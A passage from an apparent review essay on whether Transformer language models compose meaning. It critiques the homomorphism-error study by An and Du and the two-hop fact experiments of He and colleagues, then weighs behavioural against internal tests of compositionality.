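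An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, tested the principle of compositionality on internal states. If a network composes, its state for "jump twice" should be calculable from its states for the parts. They trained a small function to do this calculation and called its average squared error the homomorphism error. They then inserted up to 15 meaningless words into the training inputs of small Transformers learning SCAN-like commands. The error for words like "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, while accuracy on longer commands fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve based on the error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy.

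This result is weaker than it sounds, because the meaningless words could have affected both quantities separately. An and Du therefore trained a second set of networks to keep the error low, and accuracy improved (p = 0.023). But they define the state of the whole phrase as the average of the states of its parts, and in this experiment the small function received the states of both parts. It could get the phrase's state by averaging them, whatever the network, so a low error is not evidence of composition. A network could also reduce the error by making all its states smaller. The extra training seems to have helped, but not necessarily by making the networks more compositional.

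### Equal scores, different networks

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of networks that score similarly but work differently. The researchers trained Transformers with shared layers on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that combine two facts, such as when Barack's wife was born. To answer step by step, a network first has to identify the wife. The researchers checked whether it did so by converting its internal states into words.

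The researchers left 5% of the facts out of the two-step training questions and used those facts in the test questions. One network learned its training answers within about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the correct intermediate person began to appear in its middle layers, but its accuracy on the test questions levelled off only after a million steps. Another network had also seen each of the reserved facts as the second step of a training question. It reached high accuracy too, but the correct intermediate person did not appear in its middle layers.

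He and colleagues then taught the networks 2,000 new facts. The network that identified the intermediate person could immediately answer two-step questions that began with a new fact. The other memorised the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones. Even the better network failed when the new fact came second, so it had not fully learned to combine facts.

The networks had different training data, which may explain some of this. The second network may also have represented the intermediate person in a form that this method can't detect. Chang and colleagues found that the internal states in their networks often didn't correspond to words, and warn that methods like this one can miss such states.

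### When behaviour may be enough

A behaviourist could reply that a difference between two learners doesn't matter to their users if no feasible test separates them. *From Frege to chatGPT* makes the related argument that researchers need behavioural measures to decide whether a learner is compositional. This position is reasonable, and the evidence above supports it better than one might expect. He et al. saw a difference inside their networks, but a test with new facts also revealed it. Goodale and Mascarenhas found most of their failures just by trying more phrases.

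Harder tests can also separate models that look similar on easy ones. In Qi and colleagues' experiments with grids of digits, a model half the size of the largest scored only 6 percentage points below it on the ordinary test set, but 18 points below it on the harder problems.

It is hard to know when a network has been tested enough. The network's answers to Lake and Baroni's ten phrases suggested that it was perfectly systematic, and gave no sign that it would fail completely on a quarter of the next hundred. Evidence from inside a network can help, even if it proves little by itself. For example, a missing intermediate step is a good reason to test the network with new facts.

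The reply also leaves Fodor and Pylyshyn's question open. Even if two learners gave identical answers to every possible input, we could still ask whether either one's design explains why it never fails.
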